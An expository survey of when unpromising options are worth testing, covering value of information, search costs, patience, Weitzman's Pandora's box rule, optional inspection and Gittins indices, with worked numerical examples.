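# When Unpromising Options Are Worth Testing: Option Value, Search Costs and Patience

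## When a test is worth its cost

In decision theory, an unpromising option is one whose expected value, before any test, is lower than that of the status quo, the option a person or organisation already has and keeps if nothing better turns up. People often test such options. Patients try drugs that help only a minority, and oil firms drill where most wells come up dry. Whether a test is worthwhile depends less on the option's average quality than on what the tester can do with the result. Economists study this question as search, and statisticians study it as bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options whose payoffs one learns only by using them. Writers on investment treat it as a problem of real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make or abandon an investment.

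Suppose a company's current supplier is worth 30 units of profit to it, and a rival would be worth 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The rival's expected value is 10, so a company that had to choose today should keep its current supplier. Now suppose the company can first run a test that shows for certain which kind of supplier the rival is. It switches only if the result is good, which happens one time in ten and gains it 70. Otherwise it keeps its current supplier and loses only the cost of the test. The expected gain from choosing after the test instead of before it is therefore 0.1 × 70 = 7, not counting the test's cost. This gain is called the value of information.

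The test's value depends only on the rival's outcomes above 30 and their probabilities, not on its mean of 10. If a bad rival were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the test would still be worth 7, as long as the company could run it without suffering that loss.

Scully and Terenin (2025) give a similar example in *The Gittins Index*. A searcher has one open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. One closed box holds 14 with probability one half, the other holds 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise they are empty. Their mean prizes are only 7 and 3.6, but opening either one is worthwhile because the searcher can still take the 10 afterwards. Opening the first closed box and then taking the better prize yields 11 on average, net of the cost, and doing the same with the second yields 10.6. Scully and Terenin call the average net gain over a baseline α the expected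 improvement, E[max(v − α, 0)] − c, where v is the unknown prize and c is the cost of opening the box. The box's reservation price is the baseline at which the expected improvement is zero, so a searcher offered that amount for certain would be indifferent between taking it and opening the box.

### Cost and delay

The cost c in that formula is the search cost: what the tester must pay to test an option, whether or not it then chooses the option. Results also take time. The discount factor δ is the present worth of one unit received a period later, so a higher δ means more patience. If the company pays c today, learns the result a period later and keeps using the incumbent meanwhile, then delay touches only the improvement. Write p for the probability that the rival is good, R for its worth if it is, and y for the worth of the incumbent, with a bad rival worth less than y. The test pays if

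δp(R − y) ≥ c,

and the lowest probability worth testing is c/(δ(R − y)).

Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, included the same asymmetry in a general account of paying for information. The buyer bears the cost first and benefits only after acting on the information, so the discount factor applies only to the benefit. Marschak added that delay also hurts because information goes stale, which sometimes matters more than impatience.

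Suppose the supplier test costs 5. At δ = 0.9, the expected gain has a present value of 6.3, which exceeds the cost by 1.3, so the test is worth running. At δ = 0.7, the present value is 4.9, and the test loses 0.1. The company breaks even at δ = 5/7, or about 0.71. The patient company should test any such rival with at least a 7.9% chance of being good, while the impatient one needs 10.2%. This threshold rises in proportion to the search cost, c, and also increases with the quality of the incumbent. If the present supplier were worth 60, the patient company would need a 13.9% chance. Once c exceeds δ(R − y), even a rival certain to be good would not repay the test.

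Whether a test is worth its cost depends heavily on whether the incumbent stays in use during the test. A jobseeker who holds an offer worth 30, and cannot start until a second employer has decided, has to postpone the 30 as well. The condition then becomes δp(R − y) ≥ c + (1 − δ)y. At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side rises from 5 to 8, so the test that was worth running for the company is not worth running for the jobseeker. If the first employer would withdraw the offer, the jobseeker would be giving up 30 for a prospect with a mean of 10.

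So the test is valuable because the company is free to go back. Option value is the value of being free to choose later, when more is known, though the phrase has had other meanings. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental decisions, distinguishes them. Environmental economists use "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, such as clearing a forest. Writers on investment call a closely related quantity option value or real option value. An older environmental usage concerns how much risk-averse people would pay for something in advance, which has no bearing on testing. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it exists even for the company here, which cares only about averages. But the OECD chapter points out that there is nothing to gain from delay if nothing more can be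 learned. To benefit from waiting until next month to decide, the company therefore needs both a test and the freedom to act on the result, which it lacks if a contract already binds it to its supplier.

### Information that cannot change a choice

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, among them an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each possible result, while one who chooses without the evidence must pick a single act for all of them. The agent who looks can still pick that same act every time, so looking first is at least as good. Mathematically, a sum of maxima is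 never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

In the supplier example, acting on the test result has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37. Without the test, the best choice is to keep the incumbent, which yields 30. The two figures differ because the best choice depends on the result. If the same choice were best whatever the result, the figures would be equal, and even an accurate test would add nothing to the payoff.

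Good's theorem applies only to free evidence and assumes that the agent assigns a single probability to each possibility. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories now available for them. The theorem would not cover a company that could say only that the rival's chance of being good is between 2% and 20%.

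How much a test reveals is a poor guide to its worth. Engineers measure information by probabilities alone, and the decision analyst Ronald Howard objected to this in a 1966 paper that Marschak quotes. By the engineers' measure, losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for dinner carry the same information if they are equally likely. If the rival supplier were worth either 20 or 0, with even odds, its mean would still be 10, and a perfect test would resolve one bit of uncertainty, compared with about half a bit for the original rival. Yet this more revealing test would be worth nothing, because the company would keep its present supplier after either result.

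Some tests are nevertheless at least as good as others for every decision-maker. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever the losses at stake, every set of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. This holds whenever one could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the results of the first. Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possible states of the world, such as a good rival and a bad one. Because the ranking has to hold for all decision-makers, it guarantees only that a more informative test is never worth less. For a particular company with a particular incumbent, the two tests may be worth the same, and both may be worth nothing. Marschak called an inquiry useless when it is worth no more than having no information, and showed that an informative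 test can be useless in this sense.

### Weak tests of poor options

Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are two possible states, tests can be compared by their two kinds of error, which here are passing a bad rival and failing a good one. The supplier test's accuracy is the probability that it is right, assumed here to be the same for good and bad rivals. A positive result now leaves some doubt. Switching makes sense only if the chance that the rival is good has risen above 30%, because at 30% the rival's expected value, 0.3 × 100, equals the incumbent's.

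| Accuracy | Chance of a positive result | Chance the rival is good after a positive result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 7 |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 30% | 25% | 0 |

At 75% accuracy, a positive result raises the chance that the rival is good from 10% to 25%, but the company should still ignore it. Most rivals that pass are bad, because bad rivals outnumber good ones nine to one. Marschak showed that when there are two acts to choose between, a test's value is zero up to some threshold of accuracy and then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the cost of each mistake, weighted by how often that mistake is possible. Missing a good rival costs 70 and can happen in a tenth of cases, for a weighted cost of 7. Adopting a bad one costs 30 and can happen in nine tenths, for a weighted cost of 27. The threshold is therefore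 27/(7 + 27), or about 79.4%, and above it the test's value is 7 − 34 × (1 − accuracy).

Search cost and delay raise the required accuracy further. At a cost of 5 and δ = 0.9, the company needs a test that is nearly 96% accurate. Less promising options also require more accurate tests. If the rival had a 1% chance of being good, the bound would rise to 97.7%, and a test that is right 95% of the time would be worth nothing even if it were free.

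The weights 7 and 27 also mean that, for an unpromising option, passing a bad rival is a worse error than missing a good one. A test that never passes a bad rival but misses half the good ones is worth 3.5, while a test that catches every good rival but also passes half the bad ones is worth nothing.

This flat stretch is a simple case of a more general theorem. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the conditions: there are finitely many states and results, the probabilities of the results change smoothly as the amount of information increases from zero, and the best decision moves continuously away from the one that was best with no information. Information that is ever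 worth having must therefore show increasing returns over some range. As a result, buyers facing a fixed price per unit will not buy small quantities, and their demand jumps as the price falls.

The supplier test follows this pattern. If every percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs the same, the company should buy either a perfect test or none. Ignoring delay, the perfect test is worth buying if each point costs no more than 0.14. The same pattern holds for repeated tests. One test with 75% accuracy is worth nothing, but two with independent errors are worth 2.25 together, because two positive results raise the rival's chances to 50%. Someone who judged each test by whether it would change the decision on its own would never start testing.

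The result has exceptions that matter when designing a test. Chade and Schlee note that one arises when two acts are tied beforehand. A rival with a 30% chance of being good would be worth exactly as much as the incumbent, so any accuracy above 50% would have some value. Another exception depends on how a small amount of information is defined. A test with a 10% chance of revealing the whole truth and a 90% chance of revealing nothing is worth 0.7 to the company, although it reveals very little on average. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, generalizes this point. Even the first bit of information has positive value if it comes in the most useful form available, but small amounts are worthless from almost any starting belief if they come in the least useful form. When the budget for testing a poor option is small, a test with a slim chance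 of giving a decisive answer is a better choice than one that is certain to give only a faint hint.

### Four ways for a test to pay

In all these calculations, the test is useful only if the company ends up with the rival. A more general formula removes that restriction. It subtracts the expected value of the best option before the test from the expected value of the best available option once the result is known, multiplies the difference by δ, and compares that with c. Factors other than the rival's quality can also change which option is best.

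The supplier example is a long shot because the test is useful only if the tested option itself turns out to be excellent. The formula p(R − y) measures only the expected gain from that possibility.

A test can also provide a benchmark for the status quo. The company may not know how good its current supplier is, and working with a rival for a month, even a mediocre one, may show whether late deliveries are normal in the trade or unacceptable. In a 2025 model of such trials, Zeyu He calls this benefit of a test its catalytic value. The information is useful only if the company can act on it, so learning that its supplier is poor doesn't help if it has no alternative.

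A test can also provide information about other options. An oil firm that drills an unpromising plot learns about the rock under neighbouring plots, and may drill there next or give up the whole field. The test can therefore be worthwhile even if p is zero, meaning that the firm would never choose to produce from the first plot.

Last, testing a poor option may open up new ones. A pilot plant that loses money can enable a firm to build a full-sized plant, and a badly paid apprenticeship can qualify someone for jobs they could not get before. Such a test can be worthwhile even if its result is exactly as expected, because it gives the tester more options. Its value depends on how good the new options are, how soon they become available and how much they cost to take up.

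## Testing long shots before safer options

The company in the supplier example had only one rival to test. A tester with several untested options also has to decide which to test first and when to stop. The option with the best average is often the wrong one to test first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) found the best plan for a broad class of these problems.

In Weitzman's model, a searcher faces several closed boxes. Each holds a reward, and the searcher knows the odds for each box but not the contents. The rewards are independent, so opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Each box has its own search cost and its own delay before the contents become known. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and then collects only the best reward found or a fallback reward that was available from the start. Economists call this Pandora's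 problem, the name Weitzman gave it.

### Two technologies

In Weitzman's example, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop one or both of two technologies, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, with even odds | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
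| Mean saving | 77.5 | 48 |

Alpha costs less than omega, takes less time, and has a higher mean and a higher minimum. If the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth −15 + 77.5/1.1 = 55.5, compared with −20 + 48/1.21 = 19.7 for omega. Omega's mean is lower than even the worse of alpha's two results, so omega would be unpromising to a department that had already developed alpha.

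Even so, the department should develop omega first. If it starts with alpha and alpha saves 100, it should stop, because going on to omega would be worth only 85.8. If alpha saves 55, going on is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55)/1.21 = 56.0, which is slightly better than stopping. Starting with alpha is therefore worth 55.9 overall. If the department starts with omega, it stops if omega saves 240 and otherwise develops alpha, which is worth 55.5. Starting with omega is therefore worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.21 = 56.3.

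The reason is easier to see without interest, as in the version that opens the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023). A department that starts with alpha goes on to test omega whatever alpha yields, so it always pays for both tests. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha one time in five, which saves 15 each time, or 3 on average. Both plans lead to the same technology, so the whole difference between them, 78 against 75, comes from skipping alpha when omega succeeds.

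### The reservation price

Weitzman ranked the boxes by their reservation prices, allowing for delay. A searcher who pays c to open a box, with z to fall back on, ends up with either z or the contents x, whichever is larger, once the result arrives. At the reservation price, that prospect is worth exactly as much as taking z now:

z = −c + δE[max(x, z)].

Since max(x, z) is z plus any excess of x over z, this rearranges to

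c = δE[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − δ)z.

The first term on the right is the expected improvement, discounted for the delay. The second is the loss from delaying z. Weitzman's searcher is thus like a jobseeker who cannot start work until the search is over. If the searcher keeps earning while searching, Weitzman subtracts those earnings from the search cost.

If a box holds R with probability p, and anything else in it is worth less than z, the equation gives

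z = (δpR − c)/(1 − δ + δp).

Omega's result takes two periods, so its discount factor is 1/1.21. This gives a reservation price of 58.0. For alpha, only the reward of 100 exceeds z, and the same formula gives a reservation price of 55.8.

The best plan is to always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. The rule is convenient because each reservation price depends on one box alone, so the searcher can calculate it as if that box were the last it would ever open. The reservation price is a special case of the Gittins index, which ranks options that can be tried repeatedly.

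### Why the rule is optimal

Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, gave a short proof for the case without delay. In the proof, an investor pays the search cost, c, whenever the searcher opens a box, and in return receives any amount by which the box's value, x, exceeds its reservation price, z. Without discounting, c = E[max(x − z, 0)], so the investor breaks even on average. The searcher opens boxes for free, but its share of each box is only the capped value, min(x, z).

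The investor's return depends on the searcher taking any opened box that holds more than its reservation price. If the searcher chooses another box instead, the excess is lost. There is no investor in the real problem, so the searcher bears this loss. On average, therefore, no plan can earn more than the capped value of the box it ends with, or more than the expected value of the largest capped value among all the boxes.

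Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation price, so a reward above its own box's reservation price is also above the reservation price of every box still closed. The searcher takes such a reward and stops. The searcher also never stops while a closed box might have a higher capped value than the best one found.

With no interest, alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140. Alpha's capped value is then 55 or 70, and omega's is 0 or 140. The expected value of the larger one is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, which is what the department expects to earn by starting with omega. Starting with alpha lowers that by 3 because, one time in ten, alpha yields 100 and omega then yields 240. In that case the department abandons alpha and loses the 30 by which alpha's payoff exceeded its cap.

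Weitzman's original proof is longer but also covers delay. It assumes the rule is right for some number of boxes, adds one more, and shows that opening the box with the highest reservation price first is always better than starting with one with a lower price.

### How patience changes the order

Omega takes twice as long as alpha, so its reservation price falls faster as the interest rate rises.

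| Interest rate | Reservation price of alpha | Reservation price of omega | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0 | 140.0 | Omega, then alpha if omega fails |
| 5% | 62.3 | 85.8 | Omega, then alpha if omega fails |
| 10% | 55.8 | 58.0 | Omega, then alpha if omega fails |
| 11% | 54.8 | 54.1 | Alpha only |
| 20% | 49.6 | 30.0 | Alpha only |

The order reverses at an interest rate of about 10.8%. Above that rate, even alpha's worse result, 55, is higher than omega's reservation price, so a department that starts with alpha never tests omega. But close to the switching point, starting with the wrong project loses very little value. At 11%, starting with alpha is worth 54.8 and starting with omega is worth 54.6.

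Impatience counts against long shots even when every test takes equally long, because a failed test delays whatever comes next. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) shows that when tests are free but slow and the search ends at the first success, the searcher should rank options by pR/(1 − δ + δp), where p is the chance of success, R is the prize and δ is the discount factor per test. As δ approaches 1, this expression approaches R, so a very patient searcher starts with the largest prize, whatever its odds. As δ approaches 0, it approaches pR, and the searcher ranks options by their expected prizes. For example, suppose one option has a 50% chance of a prize of 100 and another has a 10% chance of a prize of 300. The long shot has the lower expected prize, 30 against 50, but it should be tested first whenever δ is above two thirds.

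### Why bad outcomes don't count

Shifting probability among rewards below a box's reservation price leaves that price unchanged. At 10% interest, alpha's reservation price is 55.8, so its lower reward of 55 does not affect it. If that reward were 0, alpha on its own would be worth 30.5 instead of 55.5, and the best plan for the two technologies together would be worth 39.8 instead of 56.3, but alpha's place in the order would stay the same. Weitzman explains that the searcher could always open the box later, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search.

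A box's reservation price rises when the top of its reward distribution is more spread out. Suppose alpha yielded 155 or 0 with even odds, instead of 100 or 55. Its mean would still be 77.5, but its reservation price would rise to 101.7, so the department should open alpha first. A box's mean reward affects how much the box adds to the whole search, but it is a poor guide to when to open it.

With no delay and only two outcomes, success or nothing, the reservation price simplifies to

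z = R − c/p.

The reservation price is also the expected net gain, pR − c, divided by the probability of success. If two boxes have the same expected net gain, the searcher should therefore first open the one that is less likely to succeed. If each box costs 10 to open, a one-in-two chance of 40 and a one-in-twenty chance of 400 both have an expected net gain of 10, but their reservation prices are 20 and 200.

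### How far down the list to go

Suppose every option on a list would be worth 100 if it were good, and the searcher has a fallback worth 30. The searcher should test the options from most to least likely, stopping when one succeeds or when 100 − c/p for the next option falls below 30, where c is the cost of a test and p is the probability that the option is good. The lowest probability worth testing is therefore c/70.

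A lower search cost adds more tests when the odds of success fall slowly from one option to the next. If the odds start at 40% and halve with each option, cutting the search cost from 5 to 2.5 extends the search from three options to four. If they fall more slowly, to 40% divided by the option's rank, the same cut extends it from five options to eleven. The effect is greatest when many doubtful options have about the same odds.

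Lowering the cost of a test can move long shots up the list. Suppose one option has a 50% chance of yielding 80 and another has a 5% chance of yielding 100, and the option with the higher reservation price is tested first. If a test costs 2, the reservation prices are 76 and 60, so the safer option goes first. If a test costs 1, they are 78 and 80, so the long shot goes first, even though its mean payoff is only 5.

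Delay limits how unlikely an option can be and still be worth testing. If each result takes one period, δ is 0.9 and the fallback is delayed too, the lowest probability worth testing is (c + 3)/63. Even if c is zero, an option with less than a 4.8% chance of success isn't worth testing.

Weitzman also showed that a box's reservation price equals the value of an endless supply of identical boxes. Kleinberg and colleagues use an extreme case, in which each option holds a prize of M with probability 1/M and otherwise nothing. If M is 1,000 and a test costs 0.5, each option has a mean of 1 and a reservation price of 500. A searcher who already has a sure 400 still does better to start testing. With enough options, the searcher can expect to spend 500 on 1,000 tests and find a prize of 1,000. The gain depends on testing one option at a time and stopping at the first success. Kleinberg and colleagues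 show that almost all of it can disappear in an auction where all bidders must decide at once whether to inspect, because too many or too few of them pay for an inspection.

### When the searcher cannot come back

The reservation-price rule depends heavily on its assumptions, as Weitzman acknowledged. It may not hold for a searcher who can open only some of the boxes. For example, alpha is the better choice for a department that can develop only one technology. A binding time limit also favours less risky options. If projects pay out while the search continues, the searcher may do best to start with a cheap, modest one that they are unlikely to choose in the end.

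Deadlines can make the rule fail badly. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*, give a two-box example, filled in here with specific numbers. An expiring box, which the searcher must open in the first round or not at all, holds 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 1, and costs 0.99 to open. A lasting box, still available in the second round, holds 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and costs 0.9899. Their reservation prices are 1 and 1.01, so a searcher following the rule opens the lasting box first, for an expected net gain of about 0.01. Opening the expiring box first and keeping its contents would yield an expected net gain of 1.

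The expiring box's likely reward of 1 does not affect its place in the order, because the rule assumes that the searcher can always return for it. Here the searcher can't, so the lower tail of the box's reward distribution also matters. In a simple alternative from Qin and colleagues, the searcher chooses in advance which boxes to open and in what order, respecting the deadlines, and accepts or rejects each reward immediately. With suitable thresholds, the expected payoff is at least half that of the best possible plan.

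### Taking an option untested

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it, but many real choices don't require inspection. A student can accept a university place without visiting the campus, and people can usually keep the status quo without inspecting it. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied what happens when the searcher may take one option unopened.

Each option then needs a backup value as well as a reservation price. The backup value b is the fallback value at which the searcher is indifferent between testing the option and taking it untested, and it satisfies c = E[max(b − x, 0)]. In Doval's example, school A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to a student, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and a visit costs 0.25. The school's backup value is 2 and its reservation price is 4. If it is the only school on offer, a student should accept without visiting if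 their alternative is worth less than 2, visit first if it is worth between 2 and 4, and ignore the school if it is worth more than 4.

Now suppose there is also a school B, worth 0 or 3 with even odds, with the same visiting cost, and that the student's only other alternative is worth nothing. School B has the lower mean, 1.5 against 2.5, and the lower reservation price, so under Weitzman's rule the student would visit A first. But if the student visits B first and finds it worth 0, the student can accept A without visiting it, because A cannot be worse. This plan yields 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first and 2.5 for accepting A without visiting either school. The student should therefore visit B first, because the result shows whether A needs checking.

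A third school can make the order depend on what the student has already learned. School C is usually worth nothing, but it is worth 10 with probability 0.05 and is sometimes worth 1.5. The student should visit C first under either set of rules, then visit A next if C turns out to be worth 1.5, or B next if C turns out to be worth nothing.

Doval's result for options with two outcomes is especially useful for long shots. Suppose a safe option yields 100 with probability 0.8 and a long shot yields 185 with probability 0.1. Each yields nothing otherwise, and each test costs 10. If the searcher must test an option before taking it, the safe option goes first, because its reservation price is 87.5 and the long shot's is 85. If the searcher may take the safe option untested, that option is a fallback worth its mean of 80. This is below the long shot's reservation price, so the searcher should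 test the long shot first and take the safe option only if the long shot fails. The plan is worth 80.5, although the long shot's mean is only 18.5.

Being able to take an option untested can justify testing long shots earlier, because the searcher can take the safer option without the cost of inspecting it. But Doval proves that Weitzman's order is still optimal if all tests cost the same and the options differ only in how widely their rewards spread around a common mean. In that case, the searcher takes an option untested only when it is the last one left.

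In general, finding the best plan with optional testing is NP-hard, meaning no one has an efficient method for every case. The best plan still has a fairly simple form. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the searcher never needs more than one option in reserve to take untested, and that the order of testing changes at most once. A searcher can also do well by choosing that reserve option in advance and applying Weitzman's rule to the rest. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that the best such plan achieves at least 63% of the optimum. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, a long-overlooked 2008 paper by Guha and colleagues had already put the exact guarantee at 80%.

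### Imprecise tests and cheap first looks

When an option should be tested also depends on how precise the test is. In *Feasible Search Behavior*, Sato and Shirakawa (2024) consider searchers who learn only part of an option's value when they inspect it. For an option with two possible values, the reservation price ranges from the mean minus the search cost if the test reveals nothing to R − c/p if it reveals everything, where R is the higher value, p is its probability and c is the search cost. For a rival supplier with a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 and a test costing 5, the range is 5 to 50. At 90% accuracy, the reservation price is about 22.

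A cheap preliminary test can make a search worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025) describes a large supply of boxes that cost 100 each to open and contain either 110 or nothing, with equal probability. The boxes are not worth opening, because the average reward is only 55. But if searchers can look inside for almost nothing and pay the 100 only to collect a prize, they can keep looking until they find a full box, which takes two looks on average, and make a profit of almost 10.

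Such screening can become more useful as the searcher's fallback improves. In another example from the same paper, a job candidate has a 1% chance of being exceptional, and so worth 2 to the employer. Otherwise the candidate is worth something between 0 and 1. A full interview costs 1/3, and a short online interview that identifies exceptional candidates costs a hundredth as much. An employer with no other candidate should start with the full interview, but one who already has a candidate worth 1 should use the online interview first, because only an exceptional candidate would be an improvement.

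The best way to inspect this candidate therefore depends on the fallback, so no single number can rank the options. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a version of Weitzman's rule would still be optimal if every option had to pass through a fixed series of inspections. When the searcher can choose between kinds of inspection, the problem becomes NP-hard. Aouad and colleagues prove that the searcher should still stop exactly when the best reward found so far is at least as high as the threshold for every remaining inspection, full or partial. In their simulations, thresholds of this kind identified the best action in more than 92% of situations on average.

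### Paying in advance for later tests

Some tests need preparation, such as permits, equipment or staff. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that must explore in a fixed order and pay beforehand for access to later stages. The firm can extend its plan midway at an extra cost. The paper's oil and gas example has three stages, each of which costs 10 to inspect and yields 100 with probability one half.

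After two stages, a firm that has already paid for access to the third has a reservation price of 100 − 10/0.5 = 80. For a firm that still has to pay 10 for access, the reservation price is 60. If both have found something worth 70, the first firm should continue and the second should stop. The first firm's past spending has made its next test cheaper, so continuing is not an example of the sunk-cost fallacy.

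In the example, the firm should pay for one stage at the outset and extend its plan only after a failure, even though it will explore 1.75 stages on average. Access to one, two or three stages initially costs 10, 25 or 45, and the corresponding plans are worth 52.5, 42.5 and 25. With other costs and rewards, Sonal and colleagues find that a firm prepares for more stages than it expects to need.

### Searching without known odds

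Calculating a reservation price requires probabilities, and the searcher may have none it trusts for an unfamiliar long shot. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study a searcher who instead minimizes its largest possible regret, measured against what it would have done had it known what was in the boxes. If a single box holds either a prize u or nothing, opening it when it is empty wastes the search cost c, and leaving it closed when it is full forgoes u − c. The searcher balances these two regrets by opening the box with probability (u − c)/u, which is 95% for a prize of 100 and a cost of 5.

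With several boxes, the worst case is that at most one holds a prize. The searcher should still begin with the boxes that have the highest ratio of probability to cost in that case, as Weitzman's rule prescribes when the prizes are equal. The stopping rule changes, however, because each empty box makes it more likely that one of the others holds the prize. It can therefore make sense to open a box that would not be worth opening on its own.

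Longer lists can also discourage this searcher from starting. If the boxes have nearly equal search costs of about 10 and the prize is 100, the chance that it starts is about 90% with one box, 75% with five, 62% with ten and close to zero with twenty. The searcher is put off because it can't tell where to look, not because there may be no prize. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations or differences in search costs could get it started by giving it an order to follow.

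An expected-value maximizer would never be worse off with a longer list, since it could ignore the additions. With a search cost of 5 and nothing to fall back on, it would test an option with a one-in-ten chance of yielding 100, but not one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The regret-minimizing searcher, offered either option alone, would open it 95% of the time. Even a rough estimate of the odds is therefore valuable to someone choosing among long shots, particularly if it shows whether the odds are above or below c/R.

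## How patience changes repeated trials of a doubtful option

Weitzman's searcher pays to look into a box and collects nothing from it until the search ends. But often people can test an option only by using it, which means giving up the status quo while they test. A doctor learns how well a drug works by prescribing it, and a worker learns about a trade by working in it. One try rarely shows how good an option is, so the tester has to decide after each try whether to continue.

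This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines once nicknamed one-armed bandits. Statisticians call its options arms. In the standard version, which Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) set out in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, the arms are independent, and an arm changes only when the player chooses it.

Suppose the company from the first example can test the rival supplier only by buying from it for one period, which is enough to show whether the rival is good. The payoffs are the same as before, but now recur every period. The trial costs 20 on average, which is the 30 the company gives up less the 10 it can expect from the rival. If the rival is good, which has a one-in-ten chance, the company gains an extra 70 in every later period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, these later gains have an expected value of 0.1 × 70 × 0.9/0.1 = 63, well above the cost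 of the trial. At δ = 0.7 they are worth only 16.3, so the company should keep its current supplier.

If a good rival earns R per period and the present supplier earns y, the lowest probability worth a trial is

(1 − δ)y/(R − δy).

The threshold is 4.1% at δ = 0.9 and 11.4% at δ = 0.7, compared with 7.9% and 10.2% for the one-off test with a cost of 5. Patience matters more here because the company goes without its supplier for one period but benefits for as long as it stays in business.

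### The Gittins index

The number of situations to plan for grows very fast with the number of doubtful arms. Ten arms with 100 possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations of states. In the 1970s John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that the player doesn't need to plan for each combination. Each arm has a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends on that arm alone, and the best plan is always to use the arm with the highest index.

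*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) defines the index of a doubtful arm by letting a player choose each period between using the arm and taking a fixed payment. The player learns nothing from taking the payment, so a player who once prefers it will prefer it from then on. The index is the payment that makes the player indifferent between the two at the start. It is a reservation price expressed as a payoff per period.

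The index also has an explicit formula, which Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023) use in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*:

index = max over stopping rules of E[discounted payoffs until stopping] / E[discounted periods until stopping].

For the rival supplier, the best stopping rule is to leave after one period if the rival is bad and to stay permanently if it is good. At δ = 0.9, the expected discounted payoff is 0.1 × 100 × 10 = 100, and the expected number of discounted periods is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The index is the ratio of the two, 52.6, compared with a mean payoff of 10. At δ = 0.7, the index is 27.0, just below the present supplier's payoff of 30.

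Baas and colleagues also mention the mathematician Richard Weber's interpretation of the index as a fair charge, which leads to a short proof that the rule is optimal. In this interpretation, a casino charges a fee for each use of an arm, set so that a player who may stop at any time can just break even. That fee is the arm's index. Whenever bad results make the fee too high for the player to continue, the casino lowers it to the new index, and it never raises it. No plan can earn more on average than it pays in fees, since the player can at best break even on every arm. Because fees never rise, a player who always uses the arm with the highest fee pays the higher fees first, which makes the discounted total of fees as large as possible. That player also breaks even, and so earns as much as any plan can.

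Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials*, calculated indices for treatments that either work or fail on each patient. The table gives two of their cases, rescaled so that a treatment with an index of 0.7 ranks equally with one known to cure 70% of patients. Nobody has tried the first treatment, and every cure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The second started with the same uncertainty but has since cured 19 of 28 patients.

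| | Untried treatment | Treatment with 19 successes in 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cure rate | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Index at δ = 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.672 |
| Index at δ = 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Index at δ = 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.691 |

At δ = 0.9 the untried treatment ranks first, even though its expected cure rate is 17 percentage points lower. The gap between a treatment's index and its expected cure rate is a bonus for what the doctor may still learn. As δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this bonus grows from 0.06 to 0.20 for the untried treatment but only from 0.005 to 0.024 for the other. Katehakis and Derman point out that 1 − δ can also be the chance that the whole trial ends after any given patient, in which case the three discount factors correspond to trials of two, four and ten patients on average.

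The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. With an expected cure rate of 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the index is 0.703 for an untried treatment, 0.635 after one success and one failure, 0.537 after nine of each, and 0.504 after 99 of each. Edwards gives the general result that if two arms have the same mean, the one with the longer history has the lower index. For normally distributed payoffs, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that the index never falls when the player becomes less certain of the arm's mean.

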